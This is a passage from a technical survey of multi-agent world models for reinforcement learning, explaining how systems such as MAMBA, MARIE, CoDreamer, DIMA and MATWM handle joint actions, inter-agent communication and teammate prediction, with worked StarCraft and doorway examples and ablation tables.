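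Such a model could lose an enemy's last few health points. SIGReg only forces embeddings to differ from one another and does not control which features make them differ, so a model could satisfy it with features that are easy to predict, such as terrain. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that the best embedding recovers the complete physical state, up to a rotation or reflection, if the dynamics are linear with Gaussian noise, actions are chosen independently of the state, and joint observations reveal the whole state. StarCraft meets none of these conditions.

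One would hope that predicting rewards and deaths steers the embeddings towards what matters. MA-JEPA's gradient ablation tests this. The training-only model can send gradients back into the agents' local latent states by two routes. One comes from the outcome losses (reward, continuation and survival), and the other, at a tenth of its normal strength, comes from the embedding loss. Switching each route on or off gave these mean win rates over three SMAC maps:

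| | Embedding gradients on | Embedding gradients off |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome gradients on** | 77.0% | 71.1% |
| **Outcome gradients off** | 69.8% | 73.9% |

Training with both outcome and embedding gradients worked best, but training with only one of them worked worse than using neither. Kaplowitz and colleagues suggest that the two signals complement each other, because outcome gradients alone leave out useful information and embedding gradients alone do not favor the information that matters for control.

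Removing the embedding gradients hurt performance on the 2s3z map but helped on 3s_vs_4z, while removing the outcome gradients had the opposite effect on each. Each map was run with three seeds, and win rates on 2s3z had a standard deviation of 14.5 points across seeds, so the 3-point gap between using both gradient routes and using neither could easily be chance. All four versions kept the local embedding losses and none had a decoder, so the ablation does not test whether dropping reconstruction helps.

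## How the model accounts for the joint action

Kaplowitz and colleagues use enemy survival as their example of an outcome that a world model cannot fully predict from a single agent's action. Suppose an enemy Zealot will die in the next step only if all three Stalkers on 3s5z fire at it. If a model receives only one Stalker's observations and action, and that Stalker fires, the Zealot's survival still depends on the other two Stalkers' actions, which are missing from the model's input.

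The best such a model can do is average over what the other agents might have done. Writing $a^{-i}$ for the actions of everyone except agent $i$, its ideal prediction is

$$p(o_{t+1}^i \mid h_t^i, a_t^i) = \sum_{a_t^{-i}} p(a_t^{-i} \mid h_t^i, a_t^i)\; p(o_{t+1}^i \mid h_t^i, a_t^i, a_t^{-i}).$$

Suppose each of the other two Stalkers independently fires at the Zealot 30% of the time. When the first Stalker fires, both teammates join in and the Zealot dies in 9% of the recorded cases. If the team later learns to focus its fire and each teammate joins in 80% of the time, the figure rises to 64%. This brings back non-stationarity, and the older data makes the local model underestimate the chance that the Zealot dies.

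The averaging also makes the imagined rollouts inaccurate. In these rollouts, the current policies choose an action for every agent, but each agent's model does not use its teammates' actions. In the Stalker's model, the Zealot dies 9% of the time whether or not the teammates fire in that rollout, so coordinated fire brings no extra reward.

*NashDreamer* (2026), which trains world models for two-player zero-sum games, compares a model that receives both players' actions with one that receives only one player's. The model with both actions learned the payoffs perfectly, while the other model's error rose during training to above its level at random initialization. A model that receives only one player's action learns the opponent's current strategy as part of the game, but that strategy keeps changing. Omitting the other agents' actions probably does less harm in a cooperative team, because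 teammates have no reason to be unpredictable.

### Joint, local and communicating models

One solution is a joint model, which predicts what happens to the whole team from every agent's information and the joint action. Zhang and colleagues, who built MARIE, warn that the complexity of such a model grows exponentially with the number of agents. The model's input need not grow that fast, however. On 3s5z, eight agents with 14 actions each have 1.5 billion possible joint actions, but a neural network can take the joint action as one vector of 14 numbers per agent, or 112 numbers in total. The number of combinations the model has to predict correctly does grow exponentially, and most of them never occur in its training data. How much this harms the model depends on how well it generalizes.

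Kaplowitz and colleagues point out another drawback of a joint model. An actor that learns from the joint latent state comes to rely on information it will not have when it acts alone.

At the other extreme, each agent can have its own local model, usually with weights shared by all agents. A local model stays the same size as the team grows, and every recorded step provides one training example per agent, but the model has the averaging problem.

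Most multi-agent systems combine the two. A local model makes each agent's prediction using information it receives about the other agents. The systems differ in what information the model receives and in whether agents still need it after training.

### MAMBA's attention block

MAMBA connects the agents' local models through a communication block, a small transformer with three layers.

1. Every agent $j$ contributes its random latent $z_{t-1}^j$ and its action $a_{t-1}^j$ from the previous step. The block encodes each pair as a vector and adds a code that tells the agents apart.
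2. Learned projections turn each agent's vector into a query $q_j$, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. Agent $i$'s query is compared with every agent's key, and the results determine how much of each value goes into agent $i$'s output:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j w_{ij} v_j$$

3. After three such layers, the block returns one feature vector $e_t^i$ per agent.
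4. The recurrent network uses $e_t^i$ to update agent $i$'s memory $h_t^i$.

Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors. If a Stalker's scaled scores are 2 for itself, 2 for a second Stalker and 0 for a distant Zealot, the weights are 47%, 47% and 6%. The first Stalker's prediction then depends equally on its own action and the second Stalker's, and only slightly on the Zealot's. The block can learn such weights from the prediction losses, without anyone specifying which teammates matter.

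With this block, the memory reflects all three shots. But when the outcome is uncertain, agents can still imagine different results, because each samples its own latent. If the prior gives the Zealot a 70% chance of being dead, two agents sampling independently will disagree about whether it is dead 42% of the time. Eight agents will all agree only about 6% of the time.

Egorov and Shpilman considered sampling the agents one after another, each conditioned on those before it:

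$$p(\mathbf{z}_t \mid \mathbf{h}_t) = p(z_t^1 \mid \mathbf{h}_t)\; p(z_t^2 \mid \mathbf{h}_t, z_t^1) \cdots p(z_t^n \mid \mathbf{h}_t, z_t^1, \dots, z_t^{n-1})$$

This factorization is exact, and the second agent would know whether the first had imagined a dead Zealot. The paper rejects it because it would slow training considerably and because agents could no longer decide independently during execution.

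Their substitute is the auxiliary loss that predicts an agent's previous action from its latent state. It comes from maximizing mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Writing $H$ for entropy, the uncertainty in a quantity, the mutual information between latent state and action satisfies

$$I\big((h_t^i, z_t^i);\, a_{t-1}^i\big) = H(a_{t-1}^i) - H(a_{t-1}^i \mid h_t^i, z_t^i) \;\ge\; H(a_{t-1}^i) + \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(a_{t-1}^i \mid h_t^i, z_t^i)\big].$$

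The entropy of the recorded actions does not depend on the model, so raising the lower bound means predicting the actions better, which is what the auxiliary loss trains. If all 14 actions on 3s5z were equally common, the loss would start at about 2.6 nats and fall towards zero as the action became easier to identify from the latent state.

Egorov and Shpilman reason that a latent state tied closely to its own agent's action depends less on the other agents, so it matters less if the agents' samples disagree. But the loss does not force this. Identifying one of 14 actions takes under 4 bits, and the random latent holds 160, leaving plenty of room for information about the other agents. The loss also does not make two agents agree about the Zealot. Performance on Flatland fell a lot without the loss, so it is useful, but it may help simply because it makes the latent state register what the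 agent did.

MAMBA's agents keep using the communication block after training. Each agent runs its own copy of the world model and, at every step, needs its teammates' latents and actions from the previous step. If each agent computes all the attention itself, the work per agent grows with the square of the team size. Egorov and Shpilman note that agents could instead compute one vector each and exchange the results, which makes the growth linear but requires communication within every layer. Where the environment has a natural notion of distance, agents can ignore other agents outside their neighbourhood. Trains in Flatland exchange messages only with nearby trains, while every unit in StarCraft receives messages from all the others.

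The messages come from a model trained to predict, not to maximize reward, so an agent cannot learn to send misleading ones. Egorov and Shpilman see this as a reason not to use the method when some agents are competitors, since those competitors would receive true information.

Researchers classify MAMBA differently. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multi-Agent World Modeling from a Diffusion-Inspired Perspective*, count it among the decentralized approaches because it models each agent's dynamics separately. Takayama, Yoshida and Taniguchi (2026), in *Dreamer-CPC*, group it with centralized training, and Kaplowitz and colleagues describe it as local world models with communication. All three descriptions fit, because MAMBA trains one set of weights on all agents' data and predicts each agent's future separately, but from information about the whole team.

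### MARIE's summaries

MARIE represents each agent's observation as $K = 16$ tokens and its action as one more, so a team of $n$ agents produces $n(K+1)$ tokens per step, or 136 for eight agents. Attention over the whole team therefore takes a lot of compute.

Zhang and colleagues compress the 136 token embeddings with a Perceiver, a type of transformer whose output can be much shorter than its input. It has $n$ learned query vectors, one per agent (here $n = 8$). Each query scores every embedding and uses the scores to take a weighted average, which gives eight vectors. Two further transformer layers let these vectors exchange information and produce one summary $e_t^i$ per agent. The queries require 8 × 136 = 1,088 comparisons, whereas full attention among the 136 tokens would require 18,496.

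MARIE then inserts $e_t^i$ into agent $i$'s own sequence, right after its action. The transformer that predicts the next observation never receives the other agents' tokens directly:

$$\hat{x}_{t+1,k}^i \sim p\big(\,\cdot \mid x_{\le t}^i,\; a_{\le t}^i,\; e_{\le t}^i,\; x_{t+1,<k}^i\big)$$

The summary for the Stalker has to include the fact that two teammates are also firing at the Zealot. The Perceiver trains together with the transformer on the prediction losses, so training pushes it to keep whatever information improves the predictions.

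Zhang and colleagues examined the Perceiver's attention on 2s3z and found that each agent's query attended to different tokens in some heads, while all queries attended to nearly the same tokens in others. This fits the idea that a summary contains both shared facts about the battle and facts specific to one agent, though attention maps are only suggestive evidence. MARIE still samples each agent's next observation separately, so its imagined observations can contradict each other, as MAMBA's can.

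In one of two ablations, Zhang and colleagues replaced the local models with a joint model that predicted a single sequence containing every agent's observations and actions. They compared the two designs on maps with two to seven agents. The joint model did about as well on 2s_vs_1sc, which has two agents, but on maps with more than three agents it learned much less from the same number of environment steps. It also had at least four times as many parameters and took more than twice as long to run.

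Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the exponential growth of the joint observation-action space. There are also more ordinary explanations. The local version gets one training sequence per agent from every battle, while the joint version gets a single long one. With seven agents, the joint transformer also has to compare about six times as many pairs of tokens as the seven local sequences do together. This growth is quadratic, and a better architecture might reduce it. The ablation shows only that this joint transformer scales badly, and other joint models might not.

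The other ablation kept the local models and removed the summaries. This made little difference on 3s_vs_3z, which has three agents, but noticeably lowered the win rate on maps with more agents. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents' observations become more dependent on each other as teams grow, which agrees with the averaging argument. But the maps also differ in their units and enemies, so team size may not be the only cause. A cleaner test would vary the number of agents on otherwise similar maps.

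Even with the local design, Zhang and colleagues had to shorten the imagined rollouts from 15 steps to 8 on most maps with more than five agents to fit training on one graphics card.

### Messages between neighbours

MARIE's Perceiver needs the whole team's tokens in one place, which is easy in a simulator, but robots may be able to communicate only with others nearby. *CoDreamer* (Toledo and Prorok, 2024) extended DreamerV3 to this situation with a graph neural network, which passes information along the links of a graph. Each agent is a node, and two agents are linked if they are within a communication range $C$ of each other. An agent takes a weighted average of its neighbours' features, with weights that depend on the features and the distances, and appends it to its own features.

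In CoDreamer, agents communicate at two levels. Messages within the world model improve the latent states and the predictions of rewards and episode endings. Each agent still reconstructs its observation alone. Separate messages between the actors, and between the critics, help the agents choose actions and estimate returns.

CoDreamer keeps the starting links and distances between agents for all 15 steps of an imagined rollout, because the model does not predict which agents will be in range of each other as they move. Toledo and Prorok argue that the agents that matter in the short term are mostly those already nearby, but they acknowledge that the distances may become outdated. They decided against linking all agents during imagination because the actors would then learn to rely on messages that they might not receive in the real environment.

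To check that communication improves the model itself, Toledo and Prorok built a small game in which an agent's own information is provably insufficient. Each of four agents has a state $s^i$ between 0 and 1 and must guess a target

$$y^i = 0.5 + 2\big[\,0.3\,(s^i - 0.5) + 0.7\,(\bar{s}^{\,\mathcal{N}(i)} - 0.5)\big],$$

where $\bar{s}^{\,\mathcal{N}(i)}$ is the average state of its neighbours. An agent with a state of 0.5 should guess 0.78 if its neighbours average 0.7, and 0.22 if they average 0.3. The next state depends on the neighbours in a similar way. CoDreamer came close to the best possible score and had much lower prediction losses than IDreamer, a version in which the agents share weights but exchange nothing.

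Another experiment removed one level of communication at a time. With messages only in the world model, agents did much better than IDreamer. With messages only between actors and between critics, they did worse than with no messages at all. This makes sense because the policies learn entirely from imagined rollouts, so if the model is inaccurate, even better-informed actors learn to play a game that differs from the real one.

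Toledo and Prorok concede that this game is very limited, and the results elsewhere are mixed. In the same ablation on three tasks from VMAS, a two-dimensional physics simulator for robot teams, using messages only in the world model reduced performance, and the gap between full CoDreamer and IDreamer could be due to chance. On four video-game-like tasks from the Melting Pot suite, most of CoDreamer's gain came from messages in the world model. With four runs per task, the details are uncertain, but the results suggest that communication in the model helps when agents strongly affect one another and otherwise mostly gives the model more to learn.

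### Separately trained models

MAMBA, MARIE and CoDreamer all train shared weights on data from all agents. In Dreamer-CPC (July 2026), each agent instead trains its own DreamerV3 world model, and no gradients pass between agents. The only connection between agents is a short discrete message.

A recurrent module in each agent keeps a summary $\xi_t^k$ of past messages. Like the latent state, a message has a prior and a posterior:

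$$\hat{m}_t^k \sim p(\,\cdot \mid \xi_t^k), \qquad m_t^k \sim q(\,\cdot \mid \xi_t^k, h_t^k, z_t^k)$$

Each agent updates its memory using the predicted messages of all agents, $\hat{\mathbf{m}}_t$. The agents then infer messages $\mathbf{m}_t$ from their latent states, and these help each agent reconstruct its observation. A message therefore becomes useful by helping the receiver predict what it observes, and no reward has to pass between the agents. In imagination, the agents exchange messages in the same way at every step, inferring them from imagined latent states.

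The messages are far shorter than MAMBA's. Takayama and colleagues tried a single symbol with 20 possible values, which carries at most 4.3 bits, and four symbols with 5 possible values each, which together carry up to 9.3 bits. They tested both formats on two tasks. In Observer, one agent sees which of 16 cells contains a reward, and the other has to go there and dig. In CatchApple, one agent watches a falling object, which is hidden for part of its fall, and the other has to be under it when it lands. The returns below are averages over the middle half of ten runs.

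| | Observer | CatchApple |
|---|---|---|
| Agents share their observations | 53.6 | 38.2 |
| Four symbols with 5 values | 39.9 | 28.5 |
| One symbol with 20 values | 19.7 | 20.5 |
| No communication | 0.5 | 5.9 |

In Observer, a single symbol with 20 values is enough to identify all 16 cells, yet agents using it earned only half as much reward as agents using four symbols with fewer values each. Since the channel is wide enough, the difficulty seems to be learning a good code. Takayama and colleagues did not analyse what the messages mean.

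These results show that separately trained world models can share information, but they provide little evidence about joint actions. In both tasks the observing agent can only do nothing, so the joint action is whatever the other agent does. The design may also work poorly for the three Stalkers, because the messages that reach an agent's memory date from before its teammates chose their latest actions. The messages can contain clues about what a teammate is likely to do, but they cannot show that it fired.

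### Joint prediction during training only

The agents in MAMBA, CoDreamer and Dreamer-CPC must keep communicating after training. MA-JEPA instead confines the joint action to a model used only during training. In imagined rollouts, this model predicts embeddings that reflect all three shots. The actor's own local model builds a latent state from these embeddings, and the actor receives only that state. After training, the local model uses real observations instead of the predicted embeddings.

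This requires the observation to show the result of the joint action. If a teammate's shot kills a Zealot that the agent can see, the next observation shows the death. If the Zealot is out of view, the agent would not have known about the death in the real battle either.

*Empowering Multi-Robot Cooperation via Sequential World Models* (2025) returns to the idea that Egorov and Shpilman rejected. Its robots predict one after another, each with a separate model that receives the predictions of those before it. Later robots can take earlier ones into account, but they have to wait for them.

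### One action per denoising step

DIMA, from Zhang, Li and colleagues, also takes the agents in sequence, but it predicts a single global state for the whole team. This reverses the main design choice of MARIE, which Yang Zhang also led. The DIMA team argues that local models try to predict an agent's next observation from observations and actions, while the environment itself moves from state to state under the rule $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$. Predicting the global state also avoids contradictory views, because a separate decoder produces every agent's observation from the same predicted state, so the agents agree on whether the Zealot is dead.

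DIMA is a diffusion model, a type best known for generating images, that generates the next state. Diffusion models learn by adding random noise to real examples and training a network, the denoiser, to recover the originals. To generate something new, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step.

DIMA is based on an analogy between revealing the agents' actions one at a time and removing noise step by step. The next state is very uncertain when no agent's action is known, and it becomes less uncertain as each action is revealed. Denoising also reduces uncertainty gradually, so DIMA uses one agent's action in each denoising step.

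Let $s_{t+1}^{(0)}$ be the true next state and $s_{t+1}^{(k)}$ the same state with noise of level $\sigma_k$ added, where $\sigma_n$ is so large that almost nothing of the original remains. DIMA assumes that the dynamics decompose as

$$P\big(s_{t+1}, s_{t+1}^{(1):(n)} \mid s_t, \mathbf{a}_t\big) = p\big(s_{t+1}^{(n)}\big) \prod_{k=1}^{n} p\big(s_{t+1}^{(k-1)} \mid s_{t+1}^{(k)}, a_t^k, s_t\big).$$

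With three Stalkers, the model starts from noise and predicts the next state in three steps. One step uses the third Stalker's action to make a rough guess, the next refines it with the second Stalker's action, and the last uses the first Stalker's action to produce the next state. Each step receives only one current action, so the noisy state has to retain the information from actions used in earlier steps.

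From this assumption, Zhang, Li and colleagues derive a lower bound on the log-probability of the true next state:

$$\begin{aligned} \log P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) \ge\; & \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(s_{t+1}^{(0)} \mid s_{t+1}^{(1)}, a_t^1, s_t)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[q(s_{t+1}^{(n)} \mid s_{t+1}^{(0)}) \,\|\, p(s_{t+1}^{(n)})\big] \\ & - \sum_{k=2}^{n} \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big[q(s_{t+1}^{(k-1)} \mid s_{t+1}^{(k)}, s_{t+1}^{(0)}) \,\|\, p(s_{t+1}^{(k-1)} \mid s_{t+1}^{(k)}, a_t^k, s_t)\big]\Big] \end{aligned}$$

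Here $q$ describes the noise that training adds. The expectation on the first line measures the accuracy of the final denoising step. The KL term next to it measures how much the noisiest state differs from pure noise, and this difference is almost automatically small. Most of the training signal comes from the sum on the second line, which compares each of the model's denoising steps with the ideal step. The ideal step can be computed in training because the true next state is recorded. With Gaussian noise, this comparison reduces to a squared error.

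Nothing so far says which agent should go first, and the real environment has no such order, since everyone acts at once. The same state and joint action should lead to the same prediction whatever the order. DIMA therefore averages the loss over all possible orders. It also draws the noise levels at random, which is allowed because the process that adds noise does not depend on the actions. Together, these choices leave a simple objective:

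$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\; \mathbb{E}_{k \sim \text{Uniform}\{1,\dots,n\}} \Big[ \big\lVert D_\theta(s_{t+1}^{\sigma};\, \sigma, s_t, a_t^k) - s_{t+1} \big\rVert^2 \Big]$$

For each training example, DIMA takes a recorded transition, adds a random level of noise to the next state, and picks one agent at random. The denoiser $D_\theta$ receives the noisy state, the noise level, the current state and that agent's action, and is trained to recover the true next state. It also receives the two previous states and joint actions as context.

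### What the decomposition can miss

The decomposition is an assumption about the environment, and it can fail. Suppose two Zealots would each survive one shot but not two, and both Stalkers fire at Zealot A. If we know only that one Stalker fired at A, then either A is dead, or the other Stalker fired at Zealot B and both Zealots are wounded. An early denoising step may therefore move the noisy state towards two wounded Zealots. The other Stalker's action does not correct this, because that action alone is also compatible with two wounded Zealots. Ruling out that outcome requires both actions, but each step receives at most one of them.

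The danger is smaller when the next state shows what each agent did, since the noisy state can then carry that information. This is roughly the situation in Multi-Agent MuJoCo, one of DIMA's two test suites, which divides the joints of a simulated robot among several agents. A joint's movement is good evidence of the force its agent applied. The other suite, which uses two robotic hands, also involves continuous control. Zhang, Li and colleagues did not test DIMA on StarCraft, where thresholds are common, such as the last shot that kills a unit.

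One experiment tested whether the order of the agents matters. The model predicted each of 100 recorded segments from Ant, a four-legged robot that two agents control together, with the agents in different orders. The accumulated errors were nearly identical across orders. The imagined robots looked the same for at least 10 steps but differed visibly by step 12.

The test was easy, however, because it involved only two agents. With two agents, DIMA takes four denoising steps and uses each action twice, and the test compared only the orders 2-1-1-2, 1-1-2-2 and 2-2-1-1. With six agents, there would be 720 possible orders even if DIMA used each action only once. Randomizing the order in training encourages the model to ignore it, but nothing in the network guarantees that it will.

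The more important ablation compared DIMA with a version whose denoiser receives every agent's information at once. The two performed about equally well on average, while DIMA's final results varied less between runs, though four runs per task give only a rough estimate of variance. The similar averages suggest that taking the actions one at a time does little harm to performance on these robot tasks, and that it isn't the reason DIMA achieves higher returns than MAMBA and MARIE on them. Predicting the global state, or using diffusion at all, is a more likely reason.

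### Is the complexity linear?

Zhang, Li and colleagues say that DIMA's computational complexity is linear in the size of the state space regardless of the number of agents, but elsewhere they describe the difficulty of modelling as linear in the number of agents. Their argument is based on the number of possible action combinations. With $n$ agents and $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions per agent, a joint model has to handle $|\mathcal{A}|^n$ joint actions at every denoising step, while DIMA handles $|\mathcal{A}|$.

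That count is right for a lookup table, but a joint denoiser can take the actions as a list, whose length grows linearly with the number of agents. DIMA needs one step per agent, or two per agent in teams of two, and each step has to wait for the one before. The table shows how this would work out for agents with 14 actions each and a horizon of 15.

| Agents | Joint actions | Numbers needed to list one joint action | DIMA's denoising steps per rollout |
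|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 196 | 28 | 60 |
| 8 | 1.5 billion | 112 | 120 |
| 27 | about 10^31 | 378 | 405 |

Rollout time grows at least linearly with the number of agents. A joint denoiser could keep its number of steps fixed as agents are added. DIMA could too, since it can run with a different number of steps than it was trained with, but if it used fewer steps than there are agents, the denoiser would never receive some agents' actions.

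DIMA's denoiser still receives whole joint actions for the two previous time steps, and the transformer that predicts rewards and episode endings receives them for every step. In most environments, the global state also gets longer with more agents. Experiments on Multi-Agent MuJoCo don't show this growth, because dividing the same robot among two, three or six agents leaves its state unchanged.

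DIMA reduces the number of current actions that the denoiser has to relate to each other at once, which may explain its steadier results. Zhang, Li and colleagues expect difficulties with hundreds of agents and suggest dividing such teams into groups.

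## Predicting the behaviour of other agents

In imagined rollouts, MAMBA, MARIE and DIMA get every agent's action from the current policies, which the training algorithm controls. An agent that works with a person or plays against an opponent has no access to their policy, so it has to predict their actions with either a separate predictor or the world model itself.

An action-conditioned model takes the other agents' actions as inputs, so it needs a separate source for those actions, whereas a policy-absorbing model takes only the agent's own action and treats the other agents' policies as part of the environment.

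### When a partner changes its policy

Suppose two delivery robots, A and B, often meet at a doorway that only one can pass at a time. If A goes and B waits, the team earns 1. If both go, they collide and the team loses 1. If A waits, the team earns nothing. The data contain 10,000 encounters in which A went, and B waited in 90% of them.

A policy-absorbing model learns that going earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average. Then B learns to hurry and waits only 20% of the time, so the average return from going drops to 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If the model learns equally from all recorded encounters, its prediction falls so slowly that A would have to go about 13,300 more times before it dropped below zero, and four in five of those attempts would end in a collision.

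An action-conditioned model learns that going earns 1 if B waits and costs 1 if B goes. Both facts stay true when B changes. The value of going combines them with a separate estimate of B's policy:

$$\hat{r}(\text{go}) = \sum_{b} \hat{\pi}_B(b)\; \hat{r}(\text{go}, b)$$

Under CTDE, the algorithm can use B's actual policy here, so its prediction stays correct when B changes. Otherwise A needs a learned predictor of B, and one that weights all past encounters equally adapts to changes in B as slowly as the policy-absorbing model. Keeping the predictor separate from the dynamics model helps because A can fit the predictor to recent encounters only and still use all past encounters to learn what happens at the door.

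This works only if the data cover the relevant joint actions. If B always waited in the data, the action-conditioned model would never have trained on a collision, so its prediction for one would be unreliable.

### Environment, agent and joint models

Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) give this distinction a formal basis in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*. Their definitions cover a single agent and its environment, and the paper mentions other agents only as a possible extension. The following reading treats the two robots together as the agent.

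| Model | Input | Prediction | At the doorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Future actions | Future observations | What happens if both robots go |
| Agent | Future observations | Future actions | When the robots go and when they wait |
| Joint | None | Future actions and observations | How often the robots will collide |

An action-conditioned world model is an environment model in this sense, and a predictor of B's actions is part of an agent model. A policy-absorbing model, which *NashDreamer* calls a joint-system model, accepts any action from A, like an environment model, but covers B's behaviour only as it actually occurred, like a joint model.

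Each model groups together the histories that lead to the same predictions, and these groups are its states. In the environment model, histories $h$ and $h'$ belong to the same state if

$$\Pr(O_{t:} \mid A_{t:}, h) = \Pr(O_{t:} \mid A_{t:}, h')$$

for every sequence of future actions $A_{t:}$, where $O_{t:}$ stands for the observations from time $t$ onwards. The joint model instead compares $\Pr(A_{t:}, O_{t:} \mid h)$. Suppose B has been patient in one history and pushy in another, and the robots now stand in the same places. The environment model treats the two histories as the same state, since the door works the same way in both. The joint model separates them, because a collision is more likely with a pushy B.

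A joint model can still be far simpler than an environment model. Baltieri and colleagues give an example that amounts to a hidden coin. The agent can flip the coin again or leave it alone, and either way it then gets a noisy reading of the coin. An environment model has to allow for any number of readings of the same flip, each of which can shift the odds further, so it needs infinitely many states. But if the agent always flips again after one or two extra readings, only a few of those states occur, and the joint model needs only five. An environment model restricted to the actions this agent takes has six, because it includes an extra state that marks all other actions as unsupported.

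The restricted model is small because it does not cover actions the agent never takes. A neural network that predicts recorded data well may have learned only this restricted model, and nobody would notice until an agent started to behave differently.

### MATWM's teammate predictor

MATWM's world model predicts an agent's next latent state from that agent's own latents and actions, so it is policy-absorbing. Deihim and colleagues compare teammates to the enemies in a single-agent Atari game, whose behaviour a world model also has to predict. But they add a separate module that predicts what each teammate will do next.

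The module is a transformer. It takes the agent's own latent states up to the present, $z_{0:t}$, and gives each possible action of each teammate a probability. Its loss is the cross-entropy with the actions the teammates actually took:

$$\mathcal{L}_{team} = -\sum_{i} \sum_{a} \delta(a_{t,i} = a)\, \ln \hat{p}_{t,i}(a)$$

Here $\delta$ is 1 for the action that teammate $i$ took and 0 for all others. On 3s5z, a Stalker has seven teammates with 14 actions each, so the module outputs 98 probabilities. Uniform guesses would give a loss of 7 × ln 14, or about 18.5 nats, while assigning 70% probability to each correct action would reduce it to about 2.5. Computing the loss requires the teammates' recorded actions, but the trained module takes only the agent's own latents as input, so the agents do not have to communicate.

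A stop-gradient on the latents keeps this loss from changing the encoder. Early in training the teammates act almost at random, and Deihim and colleagues did not want that noise to shape the latent state. The drawback is that the predictor can use only the information that the other losses train the encoder to keep, which may leave out details that determine a teammate's next move.

At each real step, the encoder produces the Stalker's latent state, and the predictor produces scores for the current actions of the Stalker's teammates. The actor and critic both receive these outputs and the transformer's hidden state, and the actor chooses an action. If two other Stalkers will probably fire at a Zealot, the actor can learn to add the third shot. Imagined rollouts work the same way but use predicted latents, and each agent trains alone in its own rollout.

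MATWM gives the predicted actions only to the actor and the critic. Its world model is not conditioned on them, so it still averages over what the teammates might do when it predicts what happens next. The predictor's only input is the agent's own latent history. It probably helps because it is trained directly on the teammates' recorded actions, whereas the actor would otherwise have to learn their likely behaviour from rewards.

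All agents in MATWM share one world model, so MATWM offsets their action labels to make each label identify both the action and the agent that took it. If the first agent's actions are 0, 1 and 2, the second agent's are 3, 4 and 5. On 3s5z, the labels would run from 0 to 111.

### Learning more from recent data

Because MATWM's world model also learns the teammates' policies, it has to keep relearning them as they change. The model is trained on a replay buffer of 50,000 steps, with recent steps sampled more often according to a decay factor of 0.9998. If each step of age multiplies the sampling weight by this factor, the weight halves about every 3,500 steps, and a step from 10,000 steps ago is 14% as likely to be sampled as a new one.

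At the doorway, with one encounter per step, the predicted value of going would fall below zero after about 3,800 new encounters with this weighting, instead of 13,300. However, the model also learns less from old data about things that have not changed, such as how the door works. An action-conditioned model would avoid this drawback. MATWM does sample the starting points for its imagined rollouts uniformly from the whole buffer.

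The weighting may not remove the lag completely. On the image-based tasks, MATWM's performance occasionally dips during training and then recovers. Deihim and colleagues suggest that the world model temporarily falls behind the policies, which change after every real step, but add that the dips may depend on the environment. This remains a hypothesis because they did not measure the model's prediction error during a dip, and learning curves in reinforcement learning also dip for other reasons.

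### Removing MATWM's components

Deihim and colleagues removed the teammate predictor, the recency weighting and the label offsets one at a time. The table shows median win rates in percent for the first three tasks, which are SMAC maps, and median rewards for the rest.

| Task | No teammate predictor | No recency weighting | No label offsets | Full MATWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 65.0 | 74.0 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
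| 8m | 0.0 | 52.0 | 63.0 | 65.0 |
| so_many_baneling | 0.0 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| Cooperative Pong | 56.3 | 52.1 | 38.4 | 54.5 |
| Pistonball | 90.3 | 85.1 | 88.4 | 92.6 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 130.0 | 133.5 | 135.7 | 146.8 |
| Pure Coordination | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.8 |

Without the teammate predictor, MATWM won no battles on 8m or so_many_baneling. Deihim and colleagues conclude that the predictor matters most when many agents must coordinate closely. The number of agents alone cannot explain the effect, because Pistonball has 20 agents and its results hardly changed. The zero on 8m is also surprising, since QMIX won 60% of its battles there in the same 50,000 steps without predicting teammates. QMIX has a mixing network to coordinate its agents, and MAMBA has a communication block. MATWM has neither, so its agents may rely on the predictor to coordinate.

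Removing the recency weighting lowered the score on all seven tasks. Most of the drops were small compared with the variation between runs. On 8m, for example, the win rate fell by 13 points, but win rates on that task in the main experiments had a standard deviation of 25 points across four seeds. Still, the score would be unlikely to fall on all seven tasks if the weighting made no difference.

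Removing the label offsets mattered mainly in Cooperative Pong, where the score dropped by 16. Deihim and colleagues suggest that this is because both players observe the whole board, so the observation does not show whose action the model is processing. In SMAC, the first numbers of an observation describe the agent's own unit, which helps to identify the agent. The explanation is plausible, but scores in Cooperative Pong had a standard deviation of 25, so the drop may be noise.

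### A separate part of the latent state for teammates

Leroy-Stone (2026), in *Dreaming of Others*, proposes giving teammates their own part of the latent state. The random component of a Dreamer-style RSSM becomes

$$z_t = [\,z_t^{env},\; z_t^{team}\,].$$

One decoder reconstructs the observation from $z_t^{env}$, and another predicts teammate $j$'s next action from $z_t^{team}$. The actions of all agents then update the model's memory, so the dynamics are action-conditioned. The loss for the teammate part is

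$$\mathcal{L}_{ToM} = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[-\sum_a \pi_t^j(a) \ln \hat{\pi}_t^j(a)\Big] + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_t^{team} \mid h_t) \,\|\, p(z_t^{team} \mid h_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big].$$

ToM stands for theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe or intend. The first term is a cross-entropy like MATWM's, and $\pi_t^j$ can be the recorded action. The KL term keeps the teammate latent consistent from one step to the next. Unlike MATWM, which keeps the teammates' noisy actions from affecting its encoder, this design reserves part of the latent state for predicting those actions.

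To prepare the actor to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, including people, the model samples different values of $z_t^{team}$ in imagination, so the actor practises with different kinds of partner. For example, robot A might practise with a patient B that waits 90% of the time and a pushy B that waits 20% of the time. When A then meets a new partner, it might consider both types equally likely. If it sees the partner go first once, the probability that the partner is pushy rises from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. The actor can adapt without retraining, provided the training partners included a similar one.

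The latent state may not split as intended. The observation decoder receives only $z_t^{env}$, so whenever B is visible, its position has to be in the environment part. That part may then also learn B's habits, since they help predict B's next position, and nothing in the loss prevents this.

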